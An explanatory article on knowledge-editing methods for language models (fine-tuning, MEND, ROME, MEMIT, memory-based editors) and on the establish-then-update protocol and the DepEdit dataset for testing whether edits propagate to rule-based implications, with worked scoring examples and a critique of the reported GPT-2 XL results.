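# Testing whether language models learn rules as well as facts: establish-then-update protocols for knowledge editing

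## What is a knowledge edit, and what should a test of one check?

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. A language model learns its facts from its training text, which stops at some date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model for every such change costs too much, so researchers have developed cheaper editing methods that target one fact or a batch of facts.

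Editing a fact in a language model is difficult because facts depend on one another. If a person turns out to come from a different city, their country may have to change as well. A database with explicit rules can recompute such consequences, but a language model stores its facts across many interconnected weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with no explicit record of which fact depends on which. The consequences of an edit are therefore unknown until someone questions the edited model, and what the test reveals depends heavily on which questions the tester asks.

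### Facts, rules and implications

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Franklin, city, New York City) means that Franklin D. Roosevelt is from New York City. To check whether a model has the fact, a tester turns the subject and relation into a question, "Which city was Franklin from?", and compares the answer with the object. An edit replaces only the object, for example changing the triple to (Franklin, city, London). In the narrow sense given in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), the edit succeeds if the model's answer changes from the old object to the new one.

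Testers often use counterfactual edits, which deliberately replace a true fact with a false one, such as that Roosevelt was from London. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such edits, because earlier benchmarks often used new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, and this made editing look easier than it was. When the new answer is false and starts with a low probability, there is less doubt that the edit produced it.

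A rule is an if-then statement that yields a new fact from two others. For example, if a person is from a city, and the city is in a country, then the person is from that country. The two facts that the rule needs are its premises, and the fact that follows is an implication. For Franklin, the premises are (Franklin, city, New York City) and (New York City, country, USA), and the implication is (Franklin, country, USA). This example comes from DepEdit, a question-answering dataset that Li, Arous and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*.

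Once Franklin moves to London, the rule should give (Franklin, country, UK). This also requires the premise (London, country, UK), which nobody has edited and the model must already have. New York City is still in the USA, but that fact no longer determines Franklin's country.

### How the main editing methods work

The simplest method is continued fine-tuning, which resumes ordinary training on the new answer. It computes a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to make "London" more probable, and adjusts the weights in that direction. Nothing in this procedure confines the change to Franklin. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on counterfactual edits. The new answer became more probable than the true one every time. But on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was the more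 probable one in only 10% of cases, compared with 83% before editing. Some of these poor results may come from how people applied fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes much of the failure to training on one edit at a time, which lets later edits overwrite earlier ones, and reports substantial gains from cycling through the whole set of edits.

MEND, the method of *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the same gradient but passes it through a second, much smaller network before updating the weights. This editor network is first trained on sample edits, each containing a question with its new answer, a rephrasing of that question and an unrelated question. It learns to produce updates that make the main model answer the rephrasing correctly but barely change its output on the unrelated question. The main obstacle is the size of the gradient, which has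 *d*² entries for a weight matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, where *d* can be around 10,000. However, for any single item in the training batch, that gradient is the product of two vectors of length *d*, so the editor network has to read and write only 2*d* numbers. The training doesn't include questions about what an edit implies. *PropMEND* (2025) calls the structure of MEND's training objectives a major limitation and extends the method, aiming to make edits propagate.

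ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, rewrites weights in one chosen layer. To find the layer, Meng, Bau and colleagues ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject, which usually spoiled the answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single internal state to its clean value. The states that did most to bring the right answer back lay in the middle layers, at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, and the feed-forward modules there did most of the work. ROME treats one such module as a lookup table, a matrix *W* that turns a key vector standing for the subject into a value vector standing for what the model recalls about it. The method computes a key *k*\* for "Franklin", searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "London", and then solves

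minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖² subject to *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*,

where *K* and *V* stand for the keys and values already in the table and *Ŵ* is the new matrix. In words: store the new pair exactly, and disturb the old pairs as little as possible. The solution is a formula, with no further training.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, and computes the best compromise between fitting a large batch of new pairs and preserving the old ones. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, which was applied one edit at a time. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this family of methods locate-then-edit. They found that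 spreading the change introduces errors, which grow with the size of the batch, and that computing the change directly for the first and last of the chosen layers works better.

Another method, in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt usually contains more than the fact itself. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of example: some restate the new fact, some give it in answer to a reworded question, and some state a neighbouring fact that should not change. An earlier method that chose examples only for edit success made Llama-3.2-3B give the new answer 87.1% of the time but preserved only 41.0% of the neighbouring facts. Choosing examples with rewards for generalization to reworded questions and preservation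 of neighbouring facts, as well as edit success, raised these figures to 91.1% and 63.4%.

A prompt has limited room, so other methods keep the edits in an attached memory and fetch them when needed. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SERAC, in which a classifier estimates whether a question falls within the scope of any stored edit. If the probability is at least one half, a small second model answers using that edit; otherwise the question goes to the original model, which is left unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which places the relevant stored facts in the main model's prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. Memory has a clear advantage when edits keep arriving. In Jung and colleagues' test of sequential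 edits, LightEdit produced the new answer to about 95% of edited questions from zsRE, a standard question-answering set, while MEMIT produced none.

### The three usual checks

Most papers score an edit on three measures, which Jung and colleagues call reliability, generality and locality. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new object when asked the edited question, and generality means that it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality means that its answers to questions outside the edit stay the same. Other papers call these measures efficacy, generalization and specificity. Li and colleagues use specificity to cover both the second and third measures, so an edit must apply to every wording of the fact and leave other facts unchanged. They also require implication awareness, which means that the edit must change the implications that depend on the edited fact.

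Here are the questions for Franklin's move to London, with the answers of an imaginary edited model.

| What the question checks | Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact recalled | Which city was Franklin from? | London | London |
| Paraphrase works | Franklin was from which city? | London | London |
| Unrelated fact unchanged | Who was Demi Moore's child? | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis |
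| Implication updated | Which country was Franklin from? | UK | USA |

The model passes all three usual checks, but its answers still place Franklin in both London and the USA. The checks miss this because the country question is not a rewording of the city question and has a different answer. A careless tester might classify the country question as an unrelated fact and count the outdated answer "USA" as a success.

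Edits could produce such a mixture. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT do not erase the old knowledge, and that their changes do not spread to related facts as a consistent edit would require. Fine-tuning can also leave old knowledge in place. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model that had switched to the new answer could still confirm both the old and the new answer as correct when asked to verify them.

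The result of each of the three checks also depends on the questions used. zsRE tests for damage with randomly drawn facts, and on that measure fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, appeared to do little damage, with accuracy falling from 24.2% to 23.2%. CounterFact instead uses questions about neighbours, which are subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other people from New York City. The score on those questions fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Testing with paraphrases reveals a different weakness. After 2,000 edits, the memory-based editor in *EngramEdit* (2026) matched two rivals on the edited prompts but scored far higher than they did on paraphrases.

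Even a test of plain recall can overstate how well an editing method works. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using edits such as changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English. On CounterFact data, the edited models gave the new answer to between 95.6% and 98.4% of ordinary prompts. When the prompt ended in "is not", which made the new answer wrong, they still gave it between 66.9% and 76.7% of the time. These edits seem to link a name to a word largely regardless of the words between them, which makes them a poor basis for inference from the new fact.

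In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues already counted logically entailed facts, as well as paraphrases, as part of an edit's scope, with questions such as where Boris Johnson is prime minister of. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gave the wider consequences of an edit their usual name, ripple effects. Tests have adopted this wider scope unevenly. Wang and colleagues define generality to include answers that logically depend on the edited fact, but their score for it uses only paraphrases. Others now report a fourth score, portability, for whether a model can use the new fact in further reasoning. One sample question in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) asks for the country that created the music genre Hamid Drake plays, which takes two facts to answer. Multi-hop benchmarks consist of such questions. Models still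 do worse on entailed facts than on edited ones, with a gap of up to 24% reported in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026).

### Stored and derived conclusions

Suppose two models both answer "USA" when asked for Franklin's country. The first learned (Franklin, country, USA) from its training text and retrieves it as a stored fact, the same way it retrieves his city. The second hasn't stored that fact, so it derives the answer by finding Franklin's city and then that city's country. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) makes the same distinction between atomic facts, which aren't derived from other facts, and inferred facts, which follow from chaining two atomic facts through a shared bridge entity, in this case New York City.

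The two models answer every question about Franklin's country the same way as long as the premises don't change. If we move Franklin to London, the first still answers "USA" because its entry for the country hasn't changed, while the second answers "UK". Separate storage is plausible even for what looks like a single fact. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits.

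Another way to tell derivation from recall is to keep the conclusion out of the training data. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) includes both premises in the training data, leaves out the fact that follows from them, and then asks the model for that fact. A correct answer is hard to explain as recall. But this method requires control over the training data, and nobody can plausibly claim that a model trained on much of the web never saw Roosevelt's nationality. Editing a premise avoids this problem, since no ordinary text will have taught the model that Roosevelt was British.

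Some of the edits must leave the inferred fact unchanged. If Franklin moves to Boston, his city changes but his country does not. A model that answered "UK" after every change of city would appear to reason perfectly if the test only included moves to London.

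## How does the establish-then-update protocol work?

A tester who moves Franklin to London or Boston must ask about his country each time and know the right answer beforehand. This is awkward with a pretrained model, because nobody knows exactly which facts it has. Li and colleagues, who call their protocol establish-and-update, avoid this problem by supplying the facts themselves. They give the model a small knowledge set with a rule, record its answers, and then start editing. They call one run with one knowledge set a simulation, and a full test of an editing method consists of many simulations.

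### The establish phase

A knowledge set contains specific facts, unrelated facts and implications. Specific facts have the same relations as the rule's premises, and the same types of subject and object. For the rule about people, cities and countries, (Franklin, city, New York City) is a specific fact, and so is (London, country, UK), even if nobody in the set comes from London yet. Unrelated facts, such as the name of Demi Moore's child, come from elsewhere in the dataset, and the rule doesn't apply to them. Li and colleagues apply the rule to the specific facts to derive the implications, which they use as test questions.

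The tester first gives the facts and the rule to the editing method. The protocol doesn't specify what the method does with them. It may fine-tune the model on them, rewrite a few layers, or do nothing, in which case the test measures how the unedited model answers. McGill-NLP's *LogicalKnowEdit*, the code that accompanies the protocol, lets researchers add a new editing method by writing a wrapper for it and then run it on the existing tests.

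The tester then questions the model about every fact and every implication, and stores each question with the answer received. If *M* is the model at this point and *q* a question, the stored record is the set of pairs

*Q* = {(*q*, *M*(*q*))}.

The established answers are the ones the model gives, including its mistakes. If the model answers "Paris" when asked which city Marie Curie was from, the tester stores "Paris", even though the answer key has "Warsaw".

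### The update phase

The tester then copies the established model and edits each copy separately. Each copy starts from the same established answers, so the edits in one cannot affect the results of another. Within each copy, the tester gives some specific facts new answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The tester also applies the rule to the revised facts to work out which implications should change and what their new answers should be.

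The editing method receives only the new facts, such as "London" for Franklin's city, and never the answers that follow from them, such as "UK" for his country. After the edits, the tester asks all the questions again. If the edited copy then answers "UK" to the country question, the edit to his city must have caused that answer, whether the model inferred it or the edit produced it as a side effect.

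The two phases can use different methods. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that MEND performed poorly over several rounds of editing, so for the update phase they applied it to models that had been fine-tuned in the establish phase. MEND's scores in the two phases therefore come from different starting models, and a comparison of them has to account for that.

### The seven scores

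All seven scores are exact-match scores. For a model *M* and a set *D* of questions *q* with expected answers *a*, Li and colleagues define

EMS(*M*, *D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*M*(*q*) = *a*],

where the sum runs over all the pairs in *D*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer is the expected one and 0 if it is not. The score is simply the share of questions with a matching answer. There is no partial credit, so by this definition "NYC" does not match "New York City".

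The scores differ in the questions they cover and in where the expected answers come from. In the table, *M* is the established model and *M̃* is an edited copy. *S* and *I* are the specific facts and the implications, with their original right answers. *S̃* and *Ĩ* are the edited facts and the changed implications, with their new right answers. Each *Q* is a set of established answers, and a hat on *Q* means the set leaves out the edited facts or changed implications.

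| Score | Formula | Questions covered | Source of the expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Est.S | EMS(*M*, *S*) | All specific facts | Answer key |
| Est.I | EMS(*M*, *I*) | All implications | Answer key |
| Upd.S | EMS(*M̃*, *S̃*) | Edited facts | Answer key after the edits |
| Upd.I | EMS(*M̃*, *Ĩ*) | Implications that should change | Answer key after the edits |
| Cons.NS | EMS(*M̃*, *Q̂*ₛ) | Specific facts not edited | Established answers |
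| Cons.NI | EMS(*M̃*, *Q̂*ᵢ) | Implications that should not change | Established answers |
| Cons.U | EMS(*M̃*, *Q*ᵤ) | Unrelated facts | Established answers |

The first four scores measure whether the model's answers are correct. The three consistency scores measure whether the model still gives the answer it gave before the update, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose a model never learned that Curie was from Warsaw and answers "Paris" both before and after an edit to Franklin. Comparing the second answer with the answer key would make it look as if the edit had caused the mistake, so the consistency scores compare it with the model's earlier answer instead. But a method that leaves the model unchanged in the update phase gets 100% on all three consistency scores, so they mean little without Upd.S and Upd.I.

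De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) had already scored edited models against the models' own earlier answers in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They measured retain accuracy, the share of other inputs on which the edited model still gives the original model's prediction. Their concern was that people who deploy a model may have analysed and tested its predictions at length, and an edit that changes other predictions undoes some of that work. They also measured the relative loss of accuracy against the correct answers, but this can miss changes that cancel out, such as when an edit spoils one correct answer and fixes a wrong one.

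The table departs from the printed definitions only for Cons.NS. Li and colleagues print this score as EMS(*M̃*, *Q*ₛ), where *Q*ₛ, without a hat, contains the established answers to all the specific facts, including the edited ones. But they describe the score as a measure of disruption to specific facts that were not updated. Taken literally, the formula would penalise an editing method for every successful edit, because such an edit replaces the established answer.

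The reported results fit the text and rule out the printed formula, so the edited facts must have been left out of the score. Each copy in the experiments had 20 of its 24 specific facts edited. In one experiment, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.3% of the edited questions and scored 77.4% on Cons.NS. The printed formula would have counted nearly all of the 20 edited facts as mismatches, so the score could not have exceeded 20%.

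Li and colleagues compute each update score separately for every copy and then average over the copies. (Here too the printed formula differs slightly from the text: it adds up the copies' scores without dividing by their number.)

### A worked example

The toy knowledge set below has eight specific facts, four implications, two unrelated facts, and the rule about people, cities and countries. The model and its answers are invented. After the establish phase, the tester makes one copy of the model and edits two facts in it, so that Franklin is now from London and Málaga is now in Portugal. The new correct answers are in bold.

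| Type | Question | Right answer at first | Established answer | Right answer after the edits | Edited copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Which city was Franklin from? | New York City | New York City | **London** | London |
| Specific | Which city was Virginia Woolf from? | London | London | London | London |
| Specific | Which city was Marie Curie from? | Warsaw | Paris | Warsaw | Paris |
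| Specific | Which city was Pablo Picasso from? | Málaga | Málaga | Málaga | Málaga |
| Specific | Which country is New York City in? | USA | USA | USA | UK |
| Specific | Which country is London in? | UK | UK | UK | UK |
| Specific | Which country is Warsaw in? | Poland | Poland | Poland | Poland |
| Specific | Which country is Málaga in? | Spain | Spain | **Portugal** | Portugal |
| Implication | Which country was Franklin from? | USA | USA | **UK** | USA |
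| Implication | Which country was Virginia Woolf from? | UK | UK | UK | UK |
| Implication | Which country was Marie Curie from? | Poland | France | Poland | Poland |
| Implication | Which country was Pablo Picasso from? | Spain | Spain | **Portugal** | Portugal |
| Unrelated | Who was Demi Moore's child? | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis |
| Unrelated | Who is the copyright holder of IBM PC DOS? | IBM | Microsoft | IBM | Microsoft |

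We compute the establish scores by comparing the established answers with the first column of right answers. Seven of the eight specific facts match (all except Curie's city), as do three of the four implications.

For Upd.S and Upd.I, we look only at the rows with a bold answer. The copy gives both new facts correctly. Of the two implications that should have changed, it gets Picasso's country right and Franklin's wrong.

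The consistency scores compare the last column with the established answers in the remaining rows of the table. Five of the six specific facts that the tester did not edit have the same answer as before. The sixth, the country of New York City, has changed from "USA" to "UK", perhaps because the edit to Franklin also affected this fact.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Est.S | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
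| Est.I | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Upd.S | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Upd.I | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Cons.NS | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| Cons.NI | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Cons.U | 2 of 2 | 100% |

These scores measure an edit's side effects rather than the model's knowledge, so an unchanged wrong answer can count as a success. Marie Curie's city is wrong before and after the edit, which counts as a success under Cons.NS because the answer stayed the same. Her country changes from the wrong answer ("France") to the right one ("Poland"), which counts as a failure under Cons.NI because nobody edited anything that bears on Curie, so the answer should not have changed. "Microsoft" is the wrong answer to the copyright question, but it counts as a success under Cons.U because the copy kept it.

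In this example, the printed formula for Cons.NS would cover all eight specific facts and give 5 of 8, or 62.5%. Even a perfect edit that caused no damage could score only 6 of 8.

If the tester made a second copy with other edits, and that copy got neither of its two changed implications right, the reported Upd.I would be 25%, the average of 50% and 0%.

### How Li and colleagues built DepEdit

The protocol needs many knowledge sets, and for each of them a rule that a reasonable person would accept. Existing editing datasets had no if-then rules, so Li and colleagues made their own, starting from zsRE. (In the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, Li and colleagues call the dataset StandUp. It is the same dataset as DepEdit.)

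zsRE is a convenient starting point because its questions come from templates. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, built it to train systems that read a sentence and pick out a fact. They took relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts in triple form, and paid crowd workers to write questions about an unnamed *x*. For the relation between a person and a university, the workers wrote questions such as "Where did *x* graduate from?" and "What is *x*'s alma mater?". Other workers then tried to answer the questions from fresh sentences, and Levy and colleagues dropped the templates that failed too often. They ended up with 1,192 templates for 120 relations, about ten per relation. Any name can take the place of *x*, so each fact comes with several wordings of its question at no extra cost.

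To find rules, Li and colleagues looked for triangles of relations. They began with two zsRE facts that share an entity, such as (Calgary, country, Canada) and (Calgary, continent, North America), and searched Wikidata for a relation between the other two entities, here Canada and North America. If there was one, the three relations formed a triangle. The search produced about 2,500 triangles. Some of the relations were new to zsRE and had no questions, so crowd workers wrote about 900 question-answer pairs for about 150 of them. More than 700 pairs passed a manual quality check. Workers also turned the questions for each relation into a general statement, such as "[City A] is located in [Country A]".

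Each triangle gives three candidate rules, because any of its relations can be the conclusion and the other two the premises. With Calgary, the candidates are:

- If a place is in a country and the place is on a continent, then the country is on that continent.
- If a place is in a country and the country is on a continent, then the place is on that continent.
- If a place is on a continent and a country is on that continent, then the place is in that country.

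The last candidate is a bad rule because it would imply that Chicago is in Canada. Generating rules mechanically produces many like it, and Li and colleagues had to sift about 7,000 candidates.

Crowd workers also filtered the candidate rules. More than 100 people took a qualification test, and the best seven were chosen. Two of them rated each rule. Assuming the premises were true, they judged whether the conclusion must be true, was likely to be true, was unlikely to be true or must be false, or whether the premises were no use for deriving it. The instructions told them to judge the general rule and use the named examples only to help them think. About 2,000 rules received at least one favourable rating ("must be true" or "likely to be true") and went on to a second round, where both annotators had to rate the rule favourably. About 530 rules passed, roughly one in thirteen of the original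 candidates.

DepEdit can therefore include rules that aren't strictly valid. Li and colleagues did not require logical entailment because they thought a controllable store of knowledge should follow whatever rules its user supplies. They wanted the rules to be plausible enough that someone might supply them. The test treats implications that must be true and those that are only likely in the same way, since the answer key has a single right answer for each.

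The rules that passed differ in structure. In the rule about Franklin, the premises form a chain from person to city to country. Under another rule in DepEdit, if a character is from a novel and a person created that character, then that person wrote the novel. The premises are that Sherlock Holmes is a character in "The Adventure of the Three Students" and that Arthur Conan Doyle created him, and the test question is who wrote the story. The story's title occurs in the premises only as an answer, so a model would have to go backwards from the story to Holmes and then forwards from Holmes to Conan Doyle. The first rule about Calgary poses the same difficulty, because its test question is about Canada, which is also only an answer in the premises. Since ROME's edits work in only one direction, implications of this kind may well be harder to update than Franklin's country.

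### The size of a simulation

Li and colleagues arranged DepEdit's 159,264 question-answer pairs and 530 rules into 1,106 knowledge sets. Each set has 24 specific facts, 5 unrelated facts, 1 rule and 12 implications. The protocol allows several rules per set, but even one was difficult for the editing methods of 2023.

The 159,264 pairs come to exactly 144 per knowledge set, which is four times the 36 specific facts and implications in each set. This would fit a count in which each of the 36 appears once in its original form and once in each of three edited versions. If so, the total counts the same questions several times with different answers, and the number of distinct facts is much smaller.

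Li and colleagues made each of the three edited versions by drawing 20 facts at random from the set and giving them new answers. They arranged the edits so that the facts and the implications derived from them would not contradict one another. With 1,106 sets and three versions of each, a complete test of one method involves 3,318 edited copies and more than 66,000 edits.

Editing 20 of 24 specific facts is much closer to replacing the knowledge set than to correcting an error in it, and it leaves only four specific facts for Cons.NS in each copy. The number of unchanged implications is probably even smaller. In a reduced version of the test, with six facts and three implications, Li and colleagues edited four facts and "hence two implications", which suggests that each implication has its own pair of premises. If the full-sized sets follow the same pattern, at most two implications can have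 both premises among the four unedited facts. Cons.NI would then be measured on only one or two questions per copy, though averaging over the large number of copies makes up for much of this.

### Same or different wording

A model that answers correctly after an edit may have learned the fact or only the edit's wording. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by varying the question templates in three settings. They took the idea from work on revising databases, where a fact's phrasing should not affect the result.

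In the setting names, CQ and ICQ stand for consistent and inconsistent questioning, and DT and UT stand for diverse and uniform templates. Questioning is consistent if the test uses the same wording as the teaching and editing. Templates are uniform if all facts with the same relation share one wording within a knowledge set.

| Setting | Questions used for teaching and editing | Questions used for testing |
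|---|---|---|
| CQ_DT | Which city was Franklin from? Virginia Woolf was from which city? | The same |
| CQ_UT | Which city was Franklin from? Which city was Virginia Woolf from? | The same |
| ICQ_DT | Which city was Franklin from? Virginia Woolf was from which city? | What city did Franklin come from? Which city was Virginia Woolf from? |

CQ_DT is the easiest setting and serves as the baseline. Every question uses wording the model has already seen, and the questions about Franklin look different from those about Woolf.

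CQ_UT differs from CQ_DT only in that the two questions are identical except for the name, so the model has to tell the facts apart by the name alone. If an edit to Franklin also changes the answer for Woolf more often here than in CQ_DT, the edit depended too much on the surrounding words. A drop in Upd.S can have the same cause, since many of the new answers in a copy with 20 edits belong to questions of the same form and may interfere with each other.

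ICQ_DT keeps the diverse templates and changes the wording between editing and testing. A lower Upd.S than under CQ_DT means that the new answer did not carry over to other wordings. The wording also changes in the establish phase, so Est.S can fall for the same reason before any fact is edited. In the table's example, the test question for Woolf has the form in which the model learned about Franklin, so a model that relied on the question's form would be inclined to answer with Franklin's city.

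No setting combines uniform templates with a change of wording, so the test measures each difficulty separately but not the two together. The settings also cover only the specific facts. Wording is a different problem for implications, because however the tester phrases an edit to Franklin's city, it contains neither the question about his country nor the answer.

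## What did the first experiments with the protocol find?

Li and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on BART, with 110 million weights, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments compared continued fine-tuning, MEND and (on GPT-2 XL only) MEMIT with two baselines, the unedited model and random guessing among the answers that occur in the run.

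The table gives the scores for GPT-2 XL in per cent. In the "reworded" column, the test questions are worded differently from the edits.

| Method | Est.S | Upd.S | Upd.S, reworded | Cons.NS | Cons.U | Est.I | Upd.I | Cons.NI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 77.4 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 38.4 |
| MEND | 33.5 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 98.3 | 64.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 62.0 |
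| MEMIT | 34.1 | 85.2 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 94.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 94.2 |
| Unedited model | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Random guessing | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

### Recall, wording and damage

Plain fine-tuning was the most reliable way to teach GPT-2 XL facts. The model learned nearly all the facts in the establish phase and nearly all the edits in the update phase. MEMIT did well on the edits but taught the model only a third of the original facts, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. They report that MEMIT beats MEND in both phases, but its lead in the establish phase is less than one point and reverses when the test questions are reworded (14.4% for MEMIT, 20.7% for MEND).

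Rewording lowered MEMIT's Upd.S the most, from 85.2% to 56.4%, so about a third of the edits that worked in their original wording failed when the wording changed. MEND lost a similar share, even though its training includes rephrased questions. Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL lost less than four points, but fine-tuned BART fell from 89.9% to 61.2%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain GPT-2 XL's robustness.

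Giving all questions about a relation the same wording had a smaller effect on the edits. Only MEND's Upd.S dropped noticeably, from 49.5% to 43.3% on GPT-2 XL, and Li and colleagues describe the other methods' scores as almost constant. Neighbouring facts were less stable, with Cons.NS falling from 77.4% to 66.1% for fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. When questions differ only in a name, an edit about Franklin is more likely to change the model's answer about Woolf.

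The methods also damaged different facts. MEMIT left unrelated facts almost untouched but changed the model's answers on about 42% of the unedited specific facts, which have the same relations as the edited ones. Fine-tuning changed 23% of the unedited specific facts and 60% of the unrelated ones. MEND preserved specific facts best, but half of its edits failed, and failed edits are less likely to disturb other facts.

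### Did the conclusions follow?

GPT-2 XL edited by fine-tuning gave the right new answer for 9.7% of the implications that should have changed. It scored 11.7% with MEND and 0.7% with MEMIT, while random guessing scored 8.7%. The results for BART were no better, at 6.5% for fine-tuning and 11.0% for MEND.

MEMIT barely improved on the unedited GPT-2 XL, which got almost nothing right. MEMIT also scored much lower than guessing, but that comparison is less fair because the guesses came from a short list that often included the right answer, while GPT-2 XL can produce any text.

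Li and colleagues infer that MEND and MEMIT treat implications as unrelated facts, because Cons.NI is about as high as Cons.U for both methods. But the two scores are just as close for fine-tuning (38.4% and 40.4%), so the pattern is not specific to MEND and MEMIT. The paper reports both of MEMIT's scores as 94.15%, which is odd for averages over different questions and could be a copying error. MEMIT's high Cons.NI is also not very impressive, since over 99% of the established answers it was preserving were wrong.

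Could the model have missed the conclusions simply because it lacked the premises? For fine-tuning, the arithmetic rules this out. GPT-2 XL recalled 98.66% of the specific facts in the establish phase. If it recalls each fact independently of the others, the chance that it has both premises of an implication is

0.9866 × 0.9866 ≈ 0.973.

Whether the model's misses were independent hardly matters here. If each of the 12 implications has its own two premises among the 24 specific facts, the 1.34% of facts that the model missed affect the most implications when no two belong to the same one. Even then, only 2 × 1.34%, or about 2.7%, of the implications have a missed premise. The model could therefore answer both premise questions for at least 97.3% of the implications. It answered only 20.0% of the implications correctly, so for at least 77% of them it could answer both premise questions but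 still got the conclusion wrong.

The gap remains under less favourable assumptions. Li and colleagues do not state which wording setting they used for the implication scores. If they used rewording, recall was 85.9%, and the model still had both premises for about 74% of the implications. In the update phase, the model had both premises about 98.6% of the time when both were edited, and about 77% of the time when one was edited and the other had to survive the edits. Both figures are far above 9.7%.

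The same argument doesn't work for MEND and MEMIT in the establish phase. They taught the model only about a third of the facts, so if facts were learned independently, both premises were present for only 11% or 12% of the implications. Missing premises could therefore account for most of their failures. The argument does work for MEMIT in the update phase, at least where both premises were edited. Under the same assumption, both premises would be present for about 73% (0.852²) of those implications, but MEMIT's Upd.I was 0.7%.

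The failure is more striking because the model could usually have been right by repeating an answer it had just learned. In every example knowledge set that Li and colleagues print, the answer to the implication is also the answer to one of its premises. A model that has just learned that New York City is in the USA only has to repeat "USA" when asked about Franklin. Some of the 20% may come from such repetition, or from facts in GPT-2 XL's original training data, such as that Canada is in North America.

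*PropMEND* shows how much a model can raise its score by repeating text from the edit. It splits the questions in RippleEdits, the benchmark from the 2023 paper on ripple effects, by whether the answer appears word for word in the edit. Continued training on the new fact raised a small Llama model's score from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answer appears there, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest.

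### What gradients can and cannot explain

To find out why conclusions did not follow, Li and colleagues compared the gradients for premises and implications. Write *g*ₚ for the gradient of the log-probability of a premise's answer, and *g*ᵢ for that of the implication's answer. If training takes a small step of size *η* along *g*ₚ, the log-probability of the implication's answer changes by approximately

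*η* *g*ₚ · *g*ᵢ = *η* ‖*g*ₚ‖ ‖*g*ᵢ‖ cos(*g*ₚ, *g*ᵢ).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A high cosine therefore means that learning the premise also makes the implication's answer more probable.

The average cosine between premises and implications was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between facts whose questions merely looked alike. It was 0.77 between a fact and its paraphrase, and 0.35 between random facts. Li and colleagues conclude that updating a premise together with its implication is about as hard as updating two similar-looking facts. Since editing methods can update two such facts, they argue, the main obstacle must be working out from the premises which way to move the weights for the implication.

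This reading is possible, but the measurement gives it little support. "Which city was Franklin from?" and "Which country was Franklin from?" share most of their words, and shared wording alone could produce a cosine of about 0.5. Comparing the implications with equally similar questions that do not follow from the premise would have helped separate the effect of logic from that of wording.

Average similarity also doesn't show whether the implications with more similar gradients are the ones that update. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this pair by pair in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of an edited fact and a related fact, both computed on their original answers. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how much more probable the correct new answer to the related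 question became and how often the model produced it. The correlation between GradSim and these results reached 0.85.

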